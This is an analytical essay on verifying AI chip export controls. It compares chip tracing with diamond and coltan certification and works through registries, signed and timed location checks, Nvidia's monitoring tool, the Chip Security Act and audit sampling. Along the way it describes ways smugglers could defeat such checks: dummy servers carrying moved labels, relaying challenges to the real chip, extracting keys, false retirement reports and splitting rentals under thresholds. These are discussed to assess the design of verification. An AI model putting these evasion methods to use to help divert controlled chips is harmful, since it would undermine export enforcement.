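Nobody seems to have published a failure-by-failure comparison of diamonds, minerals and AI chips, so any answer is largely an inference from how the older schemes failed and how chips differ from stones and ore. The closest work is *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), which likens following a chip through its shipping documents to chain-of-custody schemes for sustainable commodities and rates the method's effectiveness as low. Smugglers can forge documents or hide behind obscure companies, so the method would probably stop only the less sophisticated ones. IPIS's *Why the Kimberley Process is not the answer* opposes copying the diamond scheme even for other minerals, arguing that it hides more problems than it solves.

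Chips differ from both goods in ways that sometimes help the smuggler and sometimes the inspector.

| | Rough diamonds | Coltan | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | Over a million small-scale diggers, plus large mines | Many small mines, few smelters | One dominant designer, one dominant foundry |
| Identity of each unit | None, unless someone scans the stone | None; the tag is on the bag | A serial number, sometimes a secret key |
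| Mixing | Dealers sort stones into mixed parcels | Exporters blend ore before smelting | None, though chips can leave their servers |
| Value per kilogram | About $520,000 | Probably tens of dollars | About $2,700 for a whole server |
| Needed for use | Nothing | A smelter | A data centre with power and cooling |
| Useful life | Unlimited | Unlimited until smelting | A few years for training leading models |
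| Resale | Many times, rough or polished | A few times before smelting | Through distributors and resellers; owners can also rent them out |
| Who profits from evasion | Armed groups, smugglers, some officials | Armed groups, traders, exporters | Brokers, sellers, and buyers who want the computing power |

The diamond value comes from India's imports in 2025. The server value assumes that a server costs $350,000 and weighs 130 kilograms. The coltan value is only a rough guide. At these values, $10 million buys about 19 kilograms of diamonds, nearly 4 tonnes of servers or, at $50 a kilogram, 200 tonnes of coltan. A courier could carry the diamonds and one lorry the servers, but the coltan would fill ten lorries.

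### Why chips should be easier to trace

The best argument for tracing chips is that their production is concentrated, so a register could begin with a few large manufacturers instead of a million diggers. According to *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, from the campaign site If Anyone Builds It, TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, probably only two or three plants run the process used for most AI chips, and two or three companies dominate the special memory the chips need.

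Officials could also check the manufacturers' declarations against each other. Suppose each AI chip needs six stacks of memory and the memory makers deliver six million stacks. If the factories declare only 900,000 finished chips, the manufacturers would have to account for the other 600,000 stacks. This check wouldn't work for diamonds found in a riverbed, because there are no supplier sales to compare with the number a digger claims to have found.

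*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says it would be very difficult to build a secret factory for untraced "ghost chips" near the state of the art. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, says that tracking each chip from fabrication to a controlled data centre is technically enough to keep chips out of unauthorised hands, although theft in transit gets easier when fewer chips are needed for a violation. But such a system still needs governments to run it and companies to report honestly, and in the known smuggling cases the problems began well after the chips left the factory.

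Chips also need a lot of power and cooling. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring AI training, infers from this that data-centre operators buy most of them, and that such companies are well placed to report transfers and accept inspections. One such company, Megaspeed, runs data centres in Malaysia and bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips in two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). But it is also one of the main companies that US officials suspect of diverting chips, an allegation it denies.

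### False origins, mixed goods and moved labels

False origin should be a minor problem for chips, because hardly anyone could plausibly claim to have made one. The equivalent lie is about the end user. The men in the Super Micro case allegedly recorded a false customer for a server, much as a trader in Cameroon recorded a false country of origin for a diamond. Lying about the customer may even be easier, because setting up a shell company costs less than setting up a mine.

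Diversion is easier to investigate afterwards, though. If officials find a server in China with its serial number intact, they can ask the manufacturer who bought it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes holding the last recorded owner responsible for a diverted chip, so that every company has a reason to watch its customers. But that owner may no longer exist. Grunewald told Transformer, for *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, that smugglers usually re-export through a shell company or distributor, and that the shell companies then disappear. Under current American law, Avellar and Grunewald explain, Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for a reseller's diversion unless they knew about it in advance, though they are not allowed to deliberately avoid finding out.

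Mixing at trading hubs does less damage to chip records than to diamond records, because chips can be numbered individually. A dealer who adds 100 smuggled diamonds to a parcel of 1,000 makes all 1,100 suspect, whereas if 100 of 1,000 numbered chips go missing, the other 900 are still accounted for. Gaps in chip records come from companies that don't pass on the numbers. A few large distributors, such as Ingram Micro and Arrow, supply a much larger network of small resellers around the world, and Avellar and Grunewald consider it unfeasible to follow every chip through all of them.

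A hub's sales totals can mislead, as with Dubai's diamond trade. Nvidia recorded $104 billion in revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia orders 4-country server shipment halt, Financial Times reports*, but that figure doesn't show where the servers went.

If inspectors rely on stickers, smugglers could still put them on the wrong machines, as the hair dryer in the Super Micro case suggests. But chip smugglers have no equivalent of the mine whose output was overestimated, which left it with spare tags for nine tonnes of ore. Each server has its own number, so a smuggler has to copy a label or take it off the real machine. A check that reads an identity stored inside a working chip would be harder to fool.

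### Who would audit the auditors?

The problem of auditors depending on the companies they audit would carry over almost unchanged. Avellar and Grunewald favour checks by exporters and private auditors because BIS has too little money and outdated technology. The administration has requested $450 million for BIS in 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think this would still be too little. They suggest that BIS accredit independent auditors, but no such system exists yet. If exporters choose and pay these auditors, the auditors will face the same temptation to be lenient as ITSCI, which earns less when it suspends a large customer.

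The January 2026 rule on sales to China addresses part of this problem. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, the laboratory that tests the chips before export can't have a financial stake in any party to the sale. That rules out the most obvious conflict of interest, but the laboratory may still want more business from the exporter. The test also covers only the chips' technical capabilities, so even an honest laboratory can't vouch for what happens to them after export.

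### Could the buyer have switched the servers on?

Unlike diamonds, AI chips need electricity, so investigators can check whether a supposed buyer has enough power to run them. They could apply this check to OBON, which unnamed sources identified to Bloomberg as the buyer in the Super Micro case, according to AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*.

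The Department of Justice says the company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers but gives no unit price. Assume $350,000 for a server with eight chips, and 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server and network:

$2.5 billion ÷ $350,000 ≈ 7,100 servers

7,100 × 8 ≈ 57,000 chips

57,000 × 1.4 kW ≈ 80 MW

The indictment mentions H100, H200 and B200 chips, according to Nonpro Archive. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* lists the first two at 700 watts and the B200 at 1,000 watts. An allowance of 1.4 kilowatts therefore seems reasonable for the H100 and H200 and probably low for the B200.

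Cooling and other losses add to the power that the computers use. Digital Edge (2026), which is building a data-centre campus in Chonburi, Thailand, aims for the whole site to use 1.25 times as much power as its computers. At that ratio, computers using 80 megawatts would need a 100-megawatt site. According to Engadget's summary, officials said OBON lacked 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity.

The price is the weakest assumption. Orders in the other criminal cases averaged about $227,000 a server in 2023 and $540,000 for the newer models in Taiwan, so the table also shows the calculation at both prices.

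| Price per server | Servers | Chips | Power for servers | With cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $227,000 | 11,000 | 88,000 | 123 MW | 154 MW |
| $350,000 | 7,100 | 57,000 | 80 MW | 100 MW |
| $540,000 | 4,600 | 37,000 | 52 MW | 65 MW |

OBON's announced plans were much smaller. In May 2024 its data-centre partner, OneAsia (2024), said that OBON would install several "4K" clusters of H100 servers at a site in northern Bangkok, in a project worth over $300 million. "4K" presumably means about 4,000 chips, since the stated computing power is roughly what 4,000 H100s provide. Each cluster needs about 7 megawatts with cooling. Structure Research's *OBON partners with OneAsia for AI initiative in Bangkok, Thailand* (2024) described the contract only as "multi-megawatt". OBON would have needed about 14 of these clusters to use 57,000 chips, or nine to use the smaller number implied by the highest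 price in the table.

It would have been hard to find that much data-centre space without being noticed. According to Mondaq's *Thailand Data Center Entry Kit*, Bangkok's data centres open to tenants of any network had about 105 megawatts in total in December 2024, and all of Thailand had roughly 350 megawatts in operation that year. Digital Edge's campus, also 100 megawatts, required an $880 million loan, the largest in the history of Thai data centres, and its first building was not due to open until the end of 2026.

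This doesn't prove that OBON diverted anything, since it may have had other sites or planned to build some. But the check would have given the seller a reason to ask before the buyer had placed most of its orders, because three 4,000-chip clusters hold 1,500 servers, which cost about $525 million at the middle price.

The seller would also have needed to confirm the buyer's capacity with someone other than the buyer, since the defendants allegedly used false leases to show enough capacity. In Cameroon, officials took production figures from purchase records, so laundered diamonds raised both the production figures and the figures they were compared with. A power company's meter readings would be more independent evidence than a lease.

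Malaysia plans to require data-centre operators to disclose their electricity use and how many chips they import. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that some tenants had rented data-centre space, imported chips and later re-exported them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). According to Tom's Hardware, power use does not give an accurate chip count, because servers and cooling systems differ and new chips may wait months for installation. A hall that draws 10 megawatts holds about 5,700 chips if each uses 1.75 kilowatts including cooling, but only about 4,400 if each uses 2.25 kilowatts. Inspectors could therefore tell from power use that such a hall did not hold 57,000 chips, but they could not tell whether 500 were missing.

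The planned law will cover only chips under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). This reduces paperwork for operators but weakens the power check, because an operator could send away 1,000 controlled chips, run exempt ones in their place and still have an electricity bill consistent with its declaration.

### Computing power without the chip

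A jeweller or smelter must take delivery of diamonds or coltan to use them, but a Chinese company can rent AI chips remotely while they stay at their declared address abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. If that is right, even a perfect register of chips inside China would leave out a large part of the country's capacity.

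Mixing is also a problem when companies rent out chips. A data centre can sell time on the same machine to several customers in one day, and the machine's serial number contains no information about them. Royce Tan, an analyst in Malaysia, told The Straits Times that companies that only provide the building and power may know little about who uses the servers inside.

The November 2026 rule on remote access closes part of this gap, but buyers can work around its definitions. The Vanguard USA reports that the rule's threshold of about 750 H100 chips applies to a single data centre or to linked ones. Ten unconnected data centres could therefore rent 7,000 chips to Chinese companies, 700 each, without reaching it. Splitting up the chips would hamper a large training run, because they must constantly exchange data, but it matters less for running finished models. The rule also exempts commercial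 recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, so a supplier may have to find out what its customer's customers are computing.

The US government can revise its own definitions without asking 59 other participants, but its agencies still have to agree. According to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*, the Treasury secretary said four agencies wanted to blacklist Megaspeed while the Commerce Department, which had the power to do so, held back. The department blacklisted the company later that month. Other governments may also not consider what the US wants to prevent an offence. Asked about Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Johari said he could not see which law applied if the company had bought chips for its own data centres, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Malaysian agencies have since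 begun verifying the case.

Displacement is probably a bigger problem for chips than for coltan, because a blocked buyer can smuggle chips, rent them or switch to ones made in China. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) quotes an industry insider who expects Chinese companies to build new data centres with domestic servers next year, even if that means slower progress and lower returns. Data centres in Southeast Asia may turn to Chinese chips too.

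Displacement to worse chips is still a partial success for an export-control agency, since it delays the buyer and raises its expenses, but it may be no success for an international agreement that limits total computing power. A chip made in China never passes through an American exporter, so an exporter's register would not list it. China could also run its factories openly without disclosing how many chips they make.

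*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests tracking components and chipmaking machines, and using satellites and human sources to find unregistered plants. It rates tracking materials and parts as moderately feasible within one to three years, but says the raw materials are probably not specific enough to AI to be worth following. China's cooperation would make all of this much easier, whereas American export controls work without it.

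### When one delivery is enough

Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that chips are portable, have many civilian uses and are produced by the million every year. Without routine checks, they write, custody records could become "symbolic rather than operational". The buyers' motives make this more likely. A rebel group sells coltan for cash, so certification hurts it whenever buyers demand a discount for untagged ore. A company or state that wants AI chips needs the chips themselves and may pay a premium for them, which tighter controls can raise. If a server costs $350,000 legally and a Chinese buyer will pay $500,000, a broker can make up to $150 million on 1,000 servers, enough to pay for many shell companies and dummies.

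Such a buyer may also need only one successful delivery. An armed group has to sell minerals year after year, so a scheme that catches it after twelve months still cuts off its later income. A chip buyer can train a model in a few weeks and keep it even if someone later seizes the chips. At $350,000 a server, the $510 million shipment in the Super Micro case would have contained about 11,700 chips. Suppose one buyer linked them all, and each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's peak:

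11,700 × 4 × 10^14 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 4 × 10^23 operations a day

At that rate, the buyer would take about 25 days to pass 10^25 operations, the example ceiling in Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal. The Commerce Department's inspection came seven months after the alleged diversion.

But rapid obsolescence also helps inspectors. A smuggled diamond keeps its value indefinitely, while a buyer who wants to stay at the frontier must smuggle new chips every few years and risk detection each time. A tracing scheme that starts late can therefore still become effective as older, untracked chips lose importance.

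Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that hardware will remain a reliable control point. It argues that better algorithms increasingly let developers do more with fewer chips, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, and recommends controlling access to cloud computing and models as well. But it also accepts that export controls have limited Chinese companies' computing resources. Singh reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies developed their latest models on banned Blackwell chips. If that is true, the best hardware still matters a great deal to them. Inspectors will have to look for smaller and smaller batches of chips if Chatham House is right about algorithms, and they won't be able to rely on a power check that can detect 57,000 missing chips but not 500.

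## What could a chip registry, location checks and better inspections add?

To find a few hundred missing chips, officials need to record and check the locations of individual chips. A registry would record where each chip is supposed to be. Trusted servers could then check remotely whether it is there, and inspectors could check in person.

### One chip's path through a registry

Several researchers have proposed a registry of AI chips. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) includes a directory of chip owners that starts at the factory. Al Ramiah and colleagues add identity checks on buyers. If a government combined these ideas, a chip's record might develop like this:

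1. The manufacturer tests the chip and enters its unique number, along with the public key that matches the secret key inside it.
2. The server maker links the chip's number to the number of its server.
3. The seller enters the buyer, the end user and the delivery address. The seller remains responsible for the server until the buyer confirms its arrival.
4. The data centre installs the server, and the chip proves its identity by signing a random number from the registry.
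5. The owner reports every later sale, move or repair.
6. When the chip breaks or becomes obsolete, the owner hands it in for destruction and the registry closes the record.

At any moment the books should balance:

chips registered = chips installed + chips in storage or transit + chips retired

If a company has 10,000 registered chips and can account for 9,200 installed, 400 in storage or transit and 300 retired, the registry's staff would know which 100 are missing and who last held them.

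Owners could most easily abuse the registry by falsely reporting chips as retired. A data centre with 100,000 chips might lose 3,000 a year to faults. If it reports 5,000, it can sell 2,000 without leaving a gap in its records. The registry could compare failure rates between operators, but it would be safer to close a record only when someone hands in the chip.

A registry would also combine orders placed with different sellers. Suppose a company with power for 1,200 servers orders 1,000 from each of four server makers. Each maker sees an order the company could power, just as each smelter's auditor sees a plausible tonnage from the same mine. The registry would show that the company had ordered 4,000 servers, far more than it could power.

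A chip registry would not stop a smuggler from setting up a shell company and registering it as the owner. It would also initially lack the millions of chips that manufacturers have already sold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that owners declare their existing chips and inspectors confirm the declarations, with cameras or on-chip checks then monitoring the chips. This would not cover chips that nobody declares.

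Nuclear inspectors have had the same problem. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how states declare their nuclear material and international inspectors check their declarations. The early system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections. Governments then gave inspectors more power to visit suspect sites, using tips from intelligence agencies. Baker finds no known major failure of the strongest nuclear systems, though they have faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating. With a chip registry, someone would also have to look for unregistered chips.

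### What a secret key adds to a label

In the Super Micro case, smugglers allegedly peeled genuine labels off servers and stuck them on dummies. A secret key can't be moved this way, so if an inspector sent 2,000 dummies random numbers to sign, none could produce a valid signature by itself.

However, a dummy containing only a small computer could pass this test by sending the inspector's random number over the internet to the real chip in China and returning that chip's signature. To prevent this, the inspector could disconnect the machine from every network or time the answer, since relaying the number adds a delay.

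A more serious threat is that someone could extract the chip's key. Any cheap computer at the declared address could then answer as if it were the chip, without the delay a detour would add. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies this as the main security problem for remote location checks and says chips probably need better protection against tampering.

How much this matters depends on the cost of an attack. If a server with eight chips costs $350,000, each chip costs about $44,000. If a laboratory had to spend $50,000 to extract each chip's key, the smuggler's cost per chip would more than double. If one software flaw exposed the keys of a whole generation of chips, the attack would add almost nothing to the cost of each chip.

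### How a timed reply limits a chip's distance

To test a chip's location, a landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known address, sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, and this one has to go there and back, so:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

For a reply that takes 10 milliseconds:

300,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

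Mainland China is about 2,200 km from Singapore at its nearest point, and the Chinese island of Hainan is just under 2,000 km away. A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds therefore can't be in either place, but it could be in Malaysia or much of Indonesia rather than Singapore.

A slow reply proves much less. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so a reply from Bangkok, about 1,430 km away, would take at least 14 milliseconds even over a straight cable. An honest chip there would fail the 10-millisecond test. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls timing "one-sided evidence" because a dishonest operator can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows.

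The remedy is to put a server near every place where chips are supposed to be. Bangkok is roughly 800 km from the Chinese border, so a server there could rule out China for any chip that replied within 5 milliseconds. Officials could get a tighter limit by assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in fibre, so that a reply within 10 milliseconds would place a chip within 1,000 km. But a smuggler with a fast radio link might then pass the test from farther away.

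Using several servers can give a more precise position. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes converting each delay into an estimated distance and finding the location that best fits them all. But an operator can distort this estimate by delaying replies to only some of the servers, which makes the chip seem farther from them than it is. To prove that a chip is outside a forbidden country, a regulator should rely on the maximum distances that the delays allow.

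| Question | Number on a label | Signed reply | Timed, signed reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this the registered chip? | Not reliably | Yes, if the key is still secret | Yes, if the key is still secret |
| Is it within a known distance? | No | No | Yes, if the reply is fast enough |
| Who owns it? | No | No | No |
| Who is using it, and for what? | No | No | No |

### Accuracy and cost

Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have already built a rudimentary version of the test for Nvidia's H100 chips. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* reports experiments that located a newer B200 to within 79 km and an older V100 to within 298 km. The V100 result was less precise because the nearest trustworthy server was farther away. The method identifies a chip by a fingerprint of the processor instead of a manufacturer's key, so it can be used on rented chips that don't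 offer signed replies, but the guarantee is weaker.

Other estimates of the accuracy of location checks are similar. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts it at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for compulsory location checks, gives a median of about 60 miles (97 km) and says this is enough to identify a chip's country with near-perfect accuracy.

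That seems fair for Singapore or Malaysia, which are far from China. It is too optimistic for places close to China, since half of all results are worse than the median. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, and the Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest. To rule out China as a chip's location in these places, officials would need a server close to the data centre and a reply in under a millisecond.

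The location check itself is cheap. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), as cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), estimates that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* says that fewer than 500 servers could give good accuracy worldwide. A former Intel firmware engineer quoted in that article thinks Nvidia could add the function through a software update without much work. Stronger protection against physical tampering would require new research and probably new hardware.

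These estimates leave out the cost of investigating chips that don't respond. If 2 per cent of 100,000 chips were switched off on a given day for repairs, storage or lack of power, officials would have 2,000 unresponsive chips to explain, and 500 smuggled ones could go unnoticed among them. Officials could limit investigations to chips that had been unresponsive for 30 days, but the buyer in the earlier example could have finished a large training run in 25 days.

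Location checks also don't work on boxed servers, because a chip without power can't respond. A seller could limit the risk by delivering in stages. If it sent 500 servers at a time, and shipped the next 500 only after the first had responded from the right place, a dishonest buyer could divert about $175 million worth before deliveries stopped, compared with the $2.5 billion worth that OBON is said to have bought.

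Servers could also monitor each other. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, one specialist describes machines that regularly confirm that nearby machines are still there, so a thief would have to move the whole group to avoid detection. This would expose someone who removed ten servers from a hall of 1,000, but not an owner who shipped all 1,000 together.

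### What Nvidia's own tool covers

Nvidia already offers customers a free monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence. A data-centre operator installs a small program on each server, and the program sends information about the chips to an Nvidia portal, as Nvidia explained to developers in May 2026. The operator can then see its chips by site, spot overheating and check that nobody has tampered with the software. The tool was optional at first, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*.

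On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", to use the tool. This would let them verify their chips' identity and location for BIS audits. Nvidia said the tool covered more than 100,000 chips, but OBON alone may have bought more than half that many. Nvidia also promised to keep visiting customers' sites.

According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia did not give a starting date in its announcement, list the chip models or explain what would happen to companies that refused. The signed reports work only on the Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin generations. Two of the three models in the Super Micro indictment, the H100 and H200, are from an older generation, although the H100 prototype suggests that other software could cover them.

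The tool also depends on the operator to install it and keep it running. A smuggler's customer in China would leave it off. Nvidia would then receive no reports from the chip, and the requirement would be useful only if the company treated missing reports as a reason to investigate or to stop selling.

Honest companies may accept Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool if it speeds up their orders. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a base in Malaysia, said his company would adopt it if it helped customers get approval, but he worried about delays for customers who had already passed background checks (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

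### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make such checks a legal requirement. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its own version in late March 2026, about a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges.

Accounts of that vote differ. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports it as 42–0. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that the same committee voted 42–2 in January on a separate bill on export licences, so accounts that give that figure for the Chip Security Act have probably confused the two.

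The committee's text of the Chip Security Act is looser than the location-verification requirement that supporters often describe. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, quotes the text at length in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require that advanced chips abroad be covered by a "chip security mechanism" that allows "reliable verification" of whether someone has diverted them. The mechanism could be software, hardware or "periodic on-site audits".

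The law could therefore lead to daily signed replies from every chip, or to occasional visits by someone checking serial numbers against a list. It is unclear who would decide. Rehman reads the text as giving the choice to the Commerce Department, while the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* says that companies would choose and the department could demand additional measures. According to ZDNet Korea, the department could also waive some rules if they harmed American competitiveness.

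Industry's main technical objection is that the methods are unproven. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that of course they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's November announcement is better evidence that it can track chips when customers cooperate. The association's objection has merit when a skilled and wealthy owner resists tracking.

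Nvidia also objects on security grounds, under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* says that the bill explicitly forbids such features, but the passage it quotes says only that the law may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This answers the charge that Congress wants to force kill switches on Nvidia, but it wouldn't prevent a company from adding one.

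A location test does not need a kill switch, since the chip only has to sign a number and return it. Still, foreign buyers may not trust assurances about what else the software does. In summer 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips had location tracking and remote shutdown functions (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). The regulator attributed the claims to unnamed American AI experts. Even if such claims are false, they could push some lawful buyers towards other suppliers.

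Data centres kept offline, for example to protect secrets, could not respond to a landmark server. The Center for AI Safety points out that the bill lets them use on-site audits instead. This exception is sensible, but it gives smugglers a reason to claim that their data centres must stay offline, so the audits would have to be good.

Eastland reported that the version congressional leaders agreed to attach to the annual defence bill had changed little and would require either location tracking or a way to monitor inventory. Congress has not yet passed this year's bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century. If the president signs it in December 2026, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

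### How many servers must an inspector check?

An inspector doesn't have to open every server. If a known share of the servers is missing and the inspector picks servers at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is:

1 − (1 − share missing)^(number of checks)

With 5 per cent missing and 59 checks:

1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 95%

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the site, so 59 would be enough for 2,107 servers or for 20,000. At half an hour per check, one person would need about 30 hours to do 59 checks and more than 1,000 hours to check all 2,107 servers.

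This calculation assumes that the inspector recognises every fake. If good dummies fool the inspector nine times out of ten, each check finds a gap with a probability of only 0.5 per cent:

1 − 0.995^59 ≈ 26%

| Share missing | Fakes the inspector recognises | Checks | Chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | All | 59 | 95% |
| 5% | One in ten | 59 | 26% |
| 5% | One in ten | 598 | 95% |
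| 1% | All | 299 | 95% |

Improving the test therefore helps more than lengthening the visit. An inspector who has 59 machines each sign a random number learns as much as one who checks the labels on 598 machines.

The inspector should choose servers from the registry and ask to see them. Choosing from the machines in the hall can reveal dummies but not missing servers. The operator shouldn't know the selection in advance, or it would make sure that all 59 machines on the list are real.

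Sampling can also find losses that are too small for a power check to detect. If 500 of OBON's estimated 57,000 chips were missing, about 63 of its 7,100 servers would be gone, or 0.9 per cent. An inspector would need to check about 340 servers for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing, which is roughly a month's work for one person. The inspector should count servers, not chips, because smugglers usually move whole servers, so testing all eight chips in one machine reveals little more about missing machines than testing one.

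Honest operators will sometimes fail the test too. If 1 per cent of the servers at honest sites are broken, an inspector who tries 59 will find at least one broken server in about 45 per cent of visits. The rules would need a follow-up step, such as having the operator open the server and show the inspector the chips. Without one, inspectors would either accuse many honest companies or get used to accepting excuses.

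The timing of inspections matters as much as their number. Rehman criticises the committee's text because "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an operator could prepare for them. Even a surprise visit can miss a temporary diversion. If someone removes chips for 25 days to train a model and then returns them, one visit on a random day of the year has a 7 per cent chance of falling in that period. Twelve such visits would raise the chance to 57 per cent. Daily location checks would be much more likely to detect the diversion, at a fraction of the cost, and inspectors could then visit the sites where chips had stopped reporting.

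Baker roughly estimated that, under a treaty on the most compute-intensive AI development, inspecting data centres would cost about the same as, or less than, the inspections that states already accept for nuclear material. His estimate covers the visits and the interruptions to work, but not the development of secure chips.

### Who should choose the auditor?

The arithmetic holds only if inspectors report what they find. The best evidence on whether they do comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which required many factories to hire a private auditor each year. The factories chose and paid these auditors, as exporters might under a scheme for chips.

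Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment, which they published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. They divided 473 factories at random into two groups. One group went on hiring its own auditors. For the other group, the researchers changed the arrangements:

- they assigned the auditors at random;
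- they paid them a fixed fee from a central fund;
- they sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements;
- in the second year, they paid auditors partly according to their accuracy.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, while independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. The factories audited this way also reduced their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to see accurate figures.

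The experiment shows that auditors' honesty depends heavily on who hires them, since some of the same firms worked under both arrangements. But the researchers made all the changes at once, so the results don't show whether random assignment, central payment or repeated measurements mattered most. A regulator that copied only the cheapest part might get much less of the benefit.

All of this could be adapted to AI chips. Exporters could pay a small fee on each chip into a central fund, which BIS could use to send auditors it chose at random. A second team could then recheck ten of the 59 servers. If an auditor had invented a clean report for a site with 5 per cent of its servers missing, ten honest checks would have a 40 per cent chance of exposing it. After five such reports, the chance of catching the auditor at least once would be 92 per cent.

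Bribery is a greater danger when auditors check chips than when they check factory smoke, because one diverted shipment can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A signed reply makes bribery harder, because it goes directly into the registry and the auditor can't invent it. The Gujarat regulator also had legal power over every factory in the experiment. BIS has no such power over a data centre in Malaysia or Thailand, so it can send auditors there only if the host government and the operator let them in.

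## Who acts when a member state launders?

A government can refuse to admit inspectors, or it can help the smugglers. The Kimberley Process removed the Republic of Congo in 2004 for certifying far more diamonds than it mined. In the known AI chip smuggling cases, investigators have accused private companies and their staff, not the governments of the countries the chips passed through. But a tracing scheme still needs a way to deal with a complicit government, because the scheme's registry and inspections depend on local officials.

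Who acts against a member state that launders chips depends on who controls the chips. Under export controls, the United States and its allies control the supply and can stop selling to a country they distrust. Under an agreement to limit AI development, the United States and China would each hold chips and make more, and neither would trust the other's certificates.

### What transit states gain and what they forbid

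A government can have reasons not to look closely at laundering even if it takes no part in it. Malaysia approved RM350.4 billion of investments in the first nine months of 2026, including RM123.5 billion for data centres and cloud projects, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling as local AI sector*. China is also Malaysia's largest trading partner.

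Since 14 July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export American AI chips or move them through the country (The Star, *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips*, 2025). In its directive, Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (2025) threatens enforcement against anyone who falsely declares such chips or evades the permit requirement.

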